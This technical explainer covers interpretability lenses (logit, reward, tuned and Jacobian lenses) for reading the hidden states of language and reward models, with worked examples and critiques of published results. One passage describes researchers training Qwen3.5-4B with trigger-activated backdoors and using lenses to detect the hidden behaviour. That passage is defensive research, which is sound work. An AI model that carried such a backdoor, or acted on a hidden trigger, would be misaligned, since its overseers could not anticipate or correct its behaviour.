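At the last layer, a score along one of these directions only repeats information already in the output. Researchers can learn more by splitting the score into parts or computing it at an earlier layer.

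### Splitting the score over the components

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a score along w splits into one amount per component:

w·hₙ = w·h₀ + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·aₙ + w·mₙ).

This method is called direct logit attribution and goes back to the 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. For example, a model with one layer and, for now, no normalisation might have an embedding of (0.5, 0.5), an attention output of (1, 0) and an MLP output of (0.5, −1). Their sum is (2, −0.5), the state in the example above. Along w = (2, −1), the three components contribute 0.5, 2 and 2, which add up to 4.5. The logit lens would give the running totals 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5.

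Real models normalise the hidden state before the unembedding. Llama models, for instance, divide it by f(h) = ‖h‖/√d, where d is the number of entries. For (2, −0.5) this scale is 1.46, so the model's actual log-odds are 4.5/1.46 = 3.09. Dividing each contribution by the same 1.46 gives 0.34, 1.37 and 1.37, which add up to 3.09 apart from rounding. The split is therefore exact as long as the scale stays fixed at its value for this text. The other steps of standard layer normalisation are linear, so a researcher can build them into w and b.

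The condition matters when calculating what the output would be without a component. Without the MLP, the state is (1.5, 0.5), its scale is 1.12, and the log-odds are 2.5/1.12 = 2.24. This is a drop of 0.85, although the MLP's contribution was 1.37. Chlenski and colleagues separate such a change into a direct term, here 1.37, and an indirect term from the change in scale, here −0.52. Because of the indirect term, even a component perpendicular to w, whose contribution is zero, can alter the output. In their experiments removing sentences from prompts, the indirect effects were small. The calculation also holds the outputs of later layers fixed, but in a real network they would respond to the missing component.

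The logit lens recomputes the scale at every layer. In the example, its normalised readings are 1.00, 2.24 and 3.09, so the reading rises by 1.24 at the attention step and by 0.85 at the MLP, while attribution assigns 1.37 to each component. The two methods use the same direction and states, and differ only in the scale they divide by.

### The Reward Lens

A reward model has a reward head in place of the unembedding and returns a single number r for each answer to a prompt. To fit one, developers usually collect pairs of answers in which someone preferred A to B, and minimise −log σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. This loss follows from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Developers then train another model to produce answers with high scores.

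When the head has a single row w, the difference between two answers' scores is

r_A − r_B = w·(z_A − z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the normalised last hidden states at the end of each answer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts the logit lens to this direction. The resulting Reward Lens computes w·hₖ + b after every layer for both answers and records the gap between them. Nadaf then notes the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final value with the same sign, and expresses it as a fraction of the network's depth.

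Nadaf applied the lens to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, using about 695 pairs per model from RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The table gives the mean depth, its standard deviation across pairs, and the mean size of the final gap in each model's own units.

| Property compared | Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
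|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap appears only at about layer 29. Nadaf takes this as consistent with a single preference mechanism that the network assembles near the output. Attribution along w seems to support this, since the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. But it is hardly independent evidence. If the gap reaches half its size at layer 29, the last few layers must add the other half, and attribution lists the terms of the same sum. (Replacing the components' activations ranks them quite differently.)

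The Reward Lens also leaves out the final normalisation at intermediate layers. Nadaf reports that this changes the size of the readings but not the depths at which preferences form, but gives no figures for the comparison. Yet these depths are found by comparing sizes at different layers. Suppose the normalised gap is 3 at layer 16 and 4 at the end, while the scale f grows from 1 to 4. Three quarters of the preference is in place by layer 16. The gaps before normalisation are 3 and 16, so the Reward Lens would put the figure at 19%. Hidden states often grow longer from layer to layer, which would make preferences seem to form later than they do. The omission also affects the attributions. The terms in Nadaf's split add up to w·hₙ + b, which in the earlier example would be 4.5, although the model's output is 3.09.

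Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its architecture, which combines several objectives. Noise may also contribute. The method records the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final value, so when the final gap is tiny, a random fluctuation in an early layer can reach that threshold. ArmoRM's four depths increase in the same order as its four final gaps (correctness, verbosity, helpfulness, safety), while Skywork's do not. Four values can fall into order by chance, but rerunning the analysis without pairs that have very small final gaps would help determine whether noise contributes.

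### What is known about a reward head

Like a probe, a reward head is trained on labels, in this case preference labels. If the rest of the network is frozen, training the head's weights w by minimising −log σ(w·(z_A − z_B)) is logistic regression on the differences between hidden states.

The head differs in how developers use it after training. They rank answers by the number r and train another model to increase it. An objective is "known" in this sense when the formula that computes it is part of the system. However, w doesn't show whether r measures the quality of an answer. If the people who compared the answers tended to favour long ones, the head may give longer answers a higher r, and w will still be an exact given direction for r.

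For each of six concepts, Nadaf took the difference in means between contrasting examples and computed its cosine with w, Skywork's reward head. The cosine was 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.29 for helpfulness, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet their cosines are both positive and almost equal, so the examples for the six concepts probably have something else in common that the reward head responds to. The cosines are therefore weak evidence that Skywork rewards length at least as much as helpfulness. This uncertainty is about what the six concept directions represent, since w is certain to be the direction that produces r.

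Nadaf also added multiples of each concept's direction v to the hidden state and measured the reward. In Skywork, the reward rose in nearly straight lines, with slopes between 0.71 and 1.00. The library makes this change at the last layer by default, where the result follows from the formula. Adding αv to the state changes w·h by α(w·v), so the slope must be proportional to the cosine as long as the addition hardly affects the normalisation. The published figures fit this closely, with a ratio of slope to cosine between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. The straight lines therefore confirm that the head is linear but give no new information about the concepts. In ArmoRM, the ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10, as would be expected if the direction used for the cosines was not the one that produces ArmoRM's score.

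### ArmoRM's nineteen directions

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM so that people could see why an answer received its score. They took an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B, removed its head and froze the rest. They then used linear regression to fit nineteen new heads, each predicting one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, safety or code readability. They rescaled the ratings, which came from eight datasets, to run from 0 to 1. At this stage the heads were ordinary linear probes that could be fitted on a CPU.

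Wang and colleagues combined the nineteen scores into one using a gate, a small MLP that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt x and returns nineteen non-negative weights gᵢ(x) that sum to one. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt could easily trigger an unsafe answer, and a much smaller weight when the prompt is a maths problem. They trained the gate on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss and left the heads unchanged.

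There was one complication. Most of the heads' scores were strongly correlated with the score for verbosity, and since the weights can't be negative, the total would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose each λᵢ so that the correlation vanished on one reference dataset, which doesn't guarantee that it vanishes on other texts. With wᵢ for the heads' rows, v for the verbosity row and z for the normalised last state, the final score is, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt,

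R = w(x)·z, where w(x) = g₁(x)(w₁ − λ₁v) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉ − λ₁₉v).

ArmoRM has one direction, w(x), for each prompt x, rather than a single direction for all texts. The gate depends only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt are always compared along the same w(x). The sample code on the model's page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, retrieves the gate's weights and the matrix that corrects for verbosity, so a researcher can calculate w(x) for any prompt.

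Nadaf instead uses the plain mean of the nineteen rows and describes it as an approximation, but it can be a poor one. Suppose there are two objectives, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the states of answers A and B differ by (2, −1). If the gate's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, A wins by 1.7. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, B wins by 0.7. Along the mean direction, A wins by 0.5 in both cases. The mean also gives verbosity the same positive weight as the other objectives, whereas ArmoRM subtracts it. The depths of 0.64 to 0.78 therefore describe the formation of a score that ArmoRM doesn't compute. Running the lens along w(x) would avoid this problem with little extra compute.

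The heads' names are also hard to interpret because several overlap. Two heads are called "helpfulness". One predicts ratings by 200 people in the United States, and the other predicts ratings by GPT-4, which followed different instructions. "Correctness" in the first dataset is much like "truthfulness" in the second. Wang and colleagues noticed these overlaps and kept the heads separate because the raters and the instructions differed. So the honesty head predicts how GPT-4 would rate an answer's honesty under one set of instructions.

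Overlap between heads also makes the gate's weights harder to interpret. When two heads give almost the same scores, moving weight from one to the other barely changes R, so the training data only weakly determine how the gate divides weight between them. A statement such as "helpfulness supplied 40% of this score" can therefore describe the calculation exactly and still depend on which of two similar heads happened to receive more weight in training. The name of each head is also only as reliable as any other probe's label.

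ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model whose network it reuses. The score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on the benchmark's difficult conversations and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning. Since the network was frozen, both models compute the same last hidden states. These states must have contained useful information about the quality of answers that the original head did not use. A direction taken from the weights shows what the output uses, which can be much less than what the state contains.

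### A reward readout on a frozen language model

In *Reward Inside the Model*, Guo, Wu and Yu (2025) fit a reward to the hidden states of the model that writes the answers. Their method, ELHSR (Efficient Linear Hidden State Reward), is meant for systems that generate several solutions to a problem and return the one with the highest score.

For each token t of a solution, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector hₜ. One direction gives the token a reward, rₜ = w·hₜ + b. A second direction, passed through σ, gives it a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the weighted average

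R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …) / (g₁ + g₂ + …).

Since every rₜ is linear, R is also the reading of the hidden states' weighted average along w. These weights depend on the text, so R is not a linear function of the states as a whole. Guo and colleagues fitted both directions to labels for whether a solution reached the correct answer, using 6,000 problems per dataset and eight solutions per problem. They left the language model unchanged.

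For Llama 3.1 8B, ELHSR needs about 270,000 parameters, compared with 7.5 billion for Skywork's reward model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a single solution by Llama was correct 47.2% of the time. Choosing among 64 solutions raised this to 62.6% with ELHSR and 53.4% with Skywork. ELHSR had an advantage because it was trained on Llama's own solutions to similar problems, while Skywork's model is a general one. But a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues trained further on the same kind of data reached 50.4%.

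This direction is hard to classify because whether a direction is given or trained depends on the output in question. Llama would generate the same solutions without w, so w is a trained direction with respect to Llama's output, and its success shows that one can predict correctness from the hidden states. But the complete system uses R to select the solution the user sees. w is a given direction with respect to that selection, and no further evidence is needed that R determines it. ArmoRM's heads likewise became given directions when Wang and colleagues made them part of the final score. Any probe can supply a given direction once a system uses its score to determine an output.

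ELHSR also shows that the last layer matters only because most models apply their output weights there. In ELHSR, applying the layer 5 part of w to the layer 5 hidden state gives an exact contribution to R, but applying it to the layer 6 hidden state would not.

### Why the guarantee lapses at earlier layers

After the last layer, w·norm(hₙ) + b is equal to the output for every possible text. This is a stronger guarantee than any probe offers, since a probe's accuracy can fall on texts unlike those used to fit it. At an earlier layer k, leaving the normalisation aside, the reading is

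w·hₖ = w·hₙ − (the sum of w·aⱼ + w·mⱼ over all later layers j).

The score read along w at an earlier layer matches the final score only if the later layers' contributions along w sum to zero. Training constrains only the output, so it doesn't force that sum to be zero.

The later layers compute their additions from the whole of hₖ, including the parts perpendicular to w. Suppose w = (1, 0) and hₖ = (0, 3), and a later MLP copies the second entry into the first. The state becomes (3, 3) and the score rises from 0 to 3, although the information was already in hₖ. A later layer can also remove the component along w. If hₖ = (3, 0) and the next MLP adds (−3, 0), the lens shows a strong preference that never reaches the output.

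The same score can mean different things at different layers. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the next one, so applying the lens to the embedding, before the first layer, tends to return the current token. A high score for "bat" there means that the current token is "bat", while after the last layer it means that "bat" is likely to come next.

The logit lens works well in GPT-2 probably because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction keeps its role unless a layer changes it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But these are only tendencies. A network could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, which would make every intermediate reading meaningless. Real models can come close enough to this for the logit lens to fail.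 *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens does not produce plausible predictions for two other families of language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where its output looks plausible, features may be represented differently from one layer to the next.

A researcher can often see when the logit lens fails, because the top tokens are gibberish. The Reward Lens returns only a single number at each layer, so a researcher can't tell from the reading alone whether it is meaningful. Its intermediate readings therefore need testing, as a probe's do. One test would be to check, on a large set of pairs, how often the sign of the gap at layer k matches the model's final ranking. If the two rarely match, the model may not yet have formed the preference by layer k, or it may have stored it along a direction other than w. To distinguish these cases,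 a researcher can fit a map from hₖ into the coordinates of the last layer and apply w to the result.

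## Lenses that correct for the change between layers

A transport map is a matrix that carries hidden states from an early layer into the coordinates of the last one. It corrects for changes between layers that the logit lens ignores. Leaving normalisation aside, suppose that the output direction is w = (0, 1) and that the layers after layer k together rotate every state by a quarter circle, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). The logit lens gives the early state (1, 0) a score of 0 along w, although the final state it becomes scores 1. It gives the early state (0, 1) a score of 1, although the final state scores 0.

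The quarter turn is the matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying each early state by R before reading it gives the right score in both cases. Turning the direction instead has the same effect, because

w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h,

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. Here Rᵀw = (1, 0). A lens with a transport map therefore still reads the hidden state along a fixed direction, but the direction differs from layer to layer.

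One matrix describes the later layers exactly in this example. Real layers are nonlinear, and attention brings in information from other positions, so a single matrix can only approximate them, and researchers have to choose which approximation to use. The tuned lens uses a matrix fitted to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix that describes how a small change in the early state affects the final state on average.

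### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, after measuring how the logit lens fails. In the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the current input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was biased toward some tokens, giving them far more probability, averaged over many texts, than the model's final layer does.

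They measured this bias with the KL divergence between two distributions p and q, which is the average of log₂(p/q) over tokens drawn from p. It is 0 when p and q are the same, and 0.53 bits when p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.5). At most layers of GPT-Neo, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

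Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the logit lens leaves out what the later layers add, which may be far from zero even on average. The second is that the hidden states vary in different ways at different layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with very large variance. Even without these dimensions, the covariance matrices of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are.

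The tuned lens has one correction for each cause:

pₖ = softmax(U · norm(Aₖhₖ + cₖ)).

The vector cₖ represents the average addition, and the matrix Aₖ represents the change of coordinates. The fit starts from the logit lens, with Aₖ as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. It then adjusts Aₖ and cₖ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution on the same text. Belrose and colleagues ran 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and kept the model and its unembedding U fixed.

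The tuned lens is therefore trained, but without human labels, because the model's own output serves as the target. For a token with row w in U, the score before normalisation is

w·(Aₖhₖ + cₖ) = (Aₖᵀw)·hₖ + w·cₖ.

The direction Aₖᵀw combines a given direction, w, with a fitted matrix, Aₖ. Keeping w makes the fit easier. When Belrose and colleagues instead trained a new unembedding for each layer, training took considerably longer and often produced worse predictions.

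In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it was far less biased. Belrose and colleagues also found that maps fitted on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. On general text, predictions made with these maps diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than predictions made with maps fitted on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the divergence was not significantly higher.

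A map fitted to predict the output from a hidden state can give weight to parts of the state that have no effect on the output, so a good prediction does not show which parts produce it. Suppose the final value y at some position is the sum of the early value h there and a value m that attention later brings from another position. Let h and m each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Raising h alone by 1 raises y by 1, but the best linear prediction of y from h is 1.8h, because a high h usually comes with a high m. If the later layers discarded h, so that y = m, the best prediction would still be 0.8h, even though changing h would no longer change y.

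### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures effects instead of fitting predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of the early state. For the quarter turn, the Jacobian is R. For y = h + m, the rate with respect to h is 1, whatever the correlation between h and m.

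In a real network, the Jacobian differs from text to text and from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it. With hₖ(t) for the hidden state after layer k at position t,

Jₖ = average of ∂hₙ(t′)/∂hₖ(t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

They used one thousand texts of 128 tokens each, sampled from a distribution similar to the data on which language models are first trained. For every text, the calculation needs one backward pass through the network per entry of the hidden state, but it has to be done only once per model. The reading itself then takes one matrix multiplication:

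pₖ = softmax(U · norm(Jₖhₖ)).

For a token with row w in the unembedding, the score before normalisation is w·(Jₖhₖ) = (Jₖᵀw)·hₖ. The vector Jₖᵀw is the token's J-lens vector at layer k. The logit lens is the special case where Jₖ is the identity matrix, so the J-lens vector is w itself and a small change at layer k reaches the final state unaltered.

The average includes later positions because attention can carry information from one token to the prediction of a much later one. It runs over many texts because a Jacobian from a single text mixes a direction's general tendency to bring up a word with how the network uses the direction in that text. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency. A high score for "spider" therefore indicates that the state contains something that, in typical texts, makes "spider" more likely now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to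 compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading the lens's output as a prediction of the next token.

The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their hidden states are atypical. Summing should make little difference. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.

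A more serious approximation is that the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by Jₖ, although a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes. If the later layers computed y = h³, the derivative at h = 2 would be 12, so the lens would return 12 × 2 = 24 instead of the true value, 8. The lens also has no constant term like the tuned lens's cₖ.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small public model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens returns "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

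### How well the three lenses recover intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the same as the predicted output. One prompt leads through "Mars" to the answer "red". All the concepts have single-token names, and the researchers applied the lenses at one position in each prompt. A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its k highest-ranked tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

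The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

The tuned lens agreed best with the model's own next-token prediction at every layer. The J-lens agreed least, falling behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's low agreement as an advantage because they want to expose the computation that leads to an output.

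In the "Mars" example, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returned only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network's depth, before returning "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens skips ahead to the output. They think it predicts from the early state what kind of token will come next, then returns the most likely token of that kind.

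This explanation fits the way the tuned lens is trained, but the state at 38% may instead already contain "red" in a form that the J-lens doesn't read. Questions with unusual answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the tuned lens first returned a common colour and only later the right one, its early answer would be a guess based on the kind of token. In either case, the tuned lens is still the better tool for finding how early an output becomes predictable.

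Part of the tuned lens's advantage in prediction comes from the constant cₖ, which is the same for every text and so doesn't depend on the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the directions of the tuned lens and the logit lens had a cosine of about 0.9, and the outputs of the two lenses became almost identical when they removed cₖ. The better predictions at these depths therefore came from the constant. A constant may also explain part of the improvement that Belrose and colleagues measured in early layers, since one that favours common tokens predicts better than gibberish does. They used different models, though, so this would need checking.

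The recovery score counts how often an expected concept appears, but doesn't penalise a lens for ranking unrelated tokens just as high. Such tokens mattered in a test by Petrowitsch and colleagues, who did not help develop the J-lens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They extracted the main directions at each layer from the difference between the weights before and after this training. They then used a lens to turn each direction into a ranked list of tokens, and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

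Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the rank after all layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A later version, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, improved the combined result in all 12 settings. It sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages, where the weights can be negative. The weights are fitted so that the lens recovers known intermediate concepts on a set of tasks. Some of the improvement comes from these labelled examples, which the original J-lens doesn't use.

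### The J-space

Each token has one J-lens vector, and a vocabulary contains more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so a state can usually be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in many ways. For example, given the vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the state (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the first two, but it is also 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third. Because of interference, several high-scoring tokens may also reflect the same part of the state.

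To get a shorter list, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the hidden state as closely as possible with a combination of a few J-lens vectors, using non-negative weights. The J-space is the set of vectors that such combinations can produce exactly, usually with no more than 25 J-lens vectors. It is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its members may need up to 50. The combination closest to a hidden state is that state's J-space component.

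The limit of 25 comes from a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues, who added J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the match less than a vector from an equally large random set would. This typically happened after about 25 vectors in the middle layers and almost immediately in the first third of the network.

With that number of vectors, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random vectors explained. *J-Space* notes that this is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions or the information. A list of tokens therefore describes a small part of how hidden states differ from one another. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features found by another method, sparse autoencoders. Most lay outside the J-space, and these were mainly related to syntax and bookkeeping. Yet their experiments with swapped concepts show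 that changing the small J-space component can change what Claude reports.

### The Jacobian as a least-squares map

The tuned lens rests on correlations and the J-lens on effects, but under certain conditions the two approaches give the same matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use this to interpret the J-lens. Let y be the average of the final states at the present and later positions, and treat y as a function f of the early state h. The matrix that predicts y from h with the smallest squared error, allowing for a constant, is

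W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹,

where Cov(y, h) holds the covariances between the entries of y and those of h, and Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of h. A result published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981 implies that if h follows a normal distribution, W equals the average Jacobian of f. On this reading, the J-lens is approximately the best linear prediction of the average final state.

The function f(h) = h³ shows a case where the result holds and one where it fails. Its rate of change is 3h². If h has a standard normal distribution, the average rate of change and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead 0 in 98% of cases, 10 in 1% and −10 in 1%, the average rate of change is 6 but the slope is 100, because the rare large values dominate the squared error.

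In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the reading because hidden states in transformers are far from normally distributed. Some of their entries have heavy tails, and a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this with a formula for the gap between W and the average Jacobian. They also derive a separate term for the curvature of f, which no linear map can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as layer k approaches the end of the network. Yan and colleagues suggest that this explains the lens's poor results in early layers.

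The agreement near the end is weak support for the least-squares reading, though, because with few layers remaining the Jacobian is close to the identity and almost any sensible method would give a similar matrix. In the middle layers, where the J-lens is most useful, the tuned lens behaves quite differently from the J-lens. This comparison isn't decisive, since the tuned lens minimises a different error, but it suggests that what a hidden state in those layers predicts about the output differs from its effect on the output.

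Even if the hidden states were normally distributed, the least-squares slope could differ from the early state's effect, because the final state depends on more than the early state at one position. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they use the same theorem. In the example y = h + m, both h and m can be normally distributed, and the slope is still 1.8 while the effect of h is 1.

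### Which directions survive the averaging

Averaging Jacobians can produce a matrix unlike any of those that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues calculated 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-14B. In each model, the average differed from the individual matrices in its profile of strong and weak directions. The researchers then worked out which directions remain strong in the average.

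Take a direction v of length 1, and consider the effect that a small step along v has on the final state at each later position in each text. The length of Jₖv, which is the effect that remains after averaging, is the product of three factors:

‖Jₖv‖ = magnitude × steadiness × consistency.

The magnitude is the average size of the individual effects. The steadiness, which Ostrow and colleagues call lag coherence, uses the average effect over positions within each text. It is the typical size of these averages divided by the magnitude, so it is 1 if the effect is the same at every position and lower if effects at different positions cancel. The consistency, or context coherence, is the size of the average effect over all texts divided by the typical size of the average within a text. It falls when effects in different texts cancel.

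The table applies the formula to three directions whose effects all lie along one line, so each effect can be written as a signed number. For simplicity, it includes only two later positions.

| Effect of a step along v | Magnitude | Steadiness | Consistency | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at both positions in every text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +3 at one position and −1 at the other in every text | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
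| +2 at both positions in three quarters of texts, −2 in the rest | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average weights all three directions equally, although two of them affect the output twice as strongly as the third. The formula always holds because the denominators cancel, leaving ‖Jₖv‖. It helps separate the possible reasons a direction is weak in the lens.

The directions that survive also shape the vectors for individual tokens. Each J-lens vector Jₖᵀw is a mixture of the directions v that are strong in Jₖ, weighted by their strength and by how well their effect on the final state lines up with w. This may explain a result from Gurnee and colleagues, who told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", they found "orange" at the top of the lens's ranking. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the lens ranks such a theme highly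 because the theme stays the same from token to token.

None of the three factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. A step along (1, 0) always has the same effect. A step along (0, 1) has an equally large effect, but its sign alternates from one position to the next and differs at random between texts. Averaging leaves only the effect of (1, 0), so every J-lens vector points along (1, 0) or is zero. The lens covers 10% of the variance if the hidden states have variance 1 along (1, 0) and 9 along (0, 1), and 90% if the variances are swapped, although the Jacobians are the same. The theory is therefore compatible with the small share of variance in the J-space but does not predict it.

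In the same example, the J-lens does not detect the entry along (0, 1), even though the network uses it in every text. A low score can therefore mean either that the state lacks a concept or that the network uses the concept differently in different texts.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. They could control how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed, and how often its meaning was reversed. The lens ranked the variables by magnitude as predicted in every training run, and by steadiness in all but one run at one layer. The results for consistency were noisier. For the variable whose meaning was reversed half the time, the transformers' consistency was much higher than the theory predicted. They have not tested these predictions in a full-sized language model, nor the family of lenses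 they propose for features that change quickly from token to token, such as syntax.

Some evidence about which positions matter comes from a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, t′ is equal or close to t. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which the lens's top ten tokens included an intermediate concept. The average count was 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens and 22.1 when the lens used only the strongest 20% of pairs. On multi-step questions, however, using only those pairs lowered the count slightly.

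When they kept only the pairs with t′ = t, the count was 17.1, close to that of the full lens. Gurnee and colleagues' qualitative results also held when they left out the effects on later tokens. The lens's definition includes an average over later positions, but the lens apparently recovers much of the same information without that average. Yan and colleagues describe their work as unfinished.

### Single tokens, early layers and the choice of corpus

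The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all score only single tokens, a limit that Barez and colleagues also point out. For a text about blackmail, the J-lens returned the fragment "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. The list of tokens also doesn't show how they are related, for example when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank high.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. The direction for each word is Σ⁻¹δ, the formula used for probes, where δ is the mean hidden state at the ends of that word's passages minus the mean for all words. By Stein's theorem, this direction should resemble a J-lens vector if the hidden states are normally distributed.

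The template lens returned "blackmail" where the J-lens returned "black". As the intermediate concept in multi-step questions grew from one token to four, the template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant, while the J-lens's dropped sharply. But the template lens sometimes returned the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A few irrelevant words also ranked high on many texts until the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. The early answers are another reason to doubt that a map based on correlations can replace one based on effects.

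In roughly the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gives meaningful output, and their top tokens almost never agree. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early states contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian fails to decode them across so many layers. They also found a change at the same depth without using the lens. When they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, the early states changed smoothly as the proportions changed, while states from 38% of the depth onwards switched abruptly from one country to the other. This suggests that the network's processing changes there, but the early states could still contain concepts in a form that the lens can't decode. Even in the middle layers, some readings consist of tokens that Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret.

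The J-lens also depends on the texts used for the average, though their number seems to matter little. With only ten texts, the J-lens already recovered more concepts than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and going up to a thousand brought modest improvements. The kind of text could matter more. In the last row of the table, a corpus containing only texts with an effect of +2 would double the remaining effect, and one split evenly between +2 and −2 would reduce it to zero. A lens fitted on general text may therefore underrate a direction whose effect is consistent only in, say, computer code or conversations.

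The average is also specific to one model, because further training changes the layers it summarises. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, used ready-made J-lenses for its Qwen and Llama models. The available Gemma lens had been fitted on the version without instruction training, so the researchers used 100 Wikipedia passages to fit a new one on the model they were studying, and kept the original only as a secondary reading.

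## Concept lenses built from attention heads and relations

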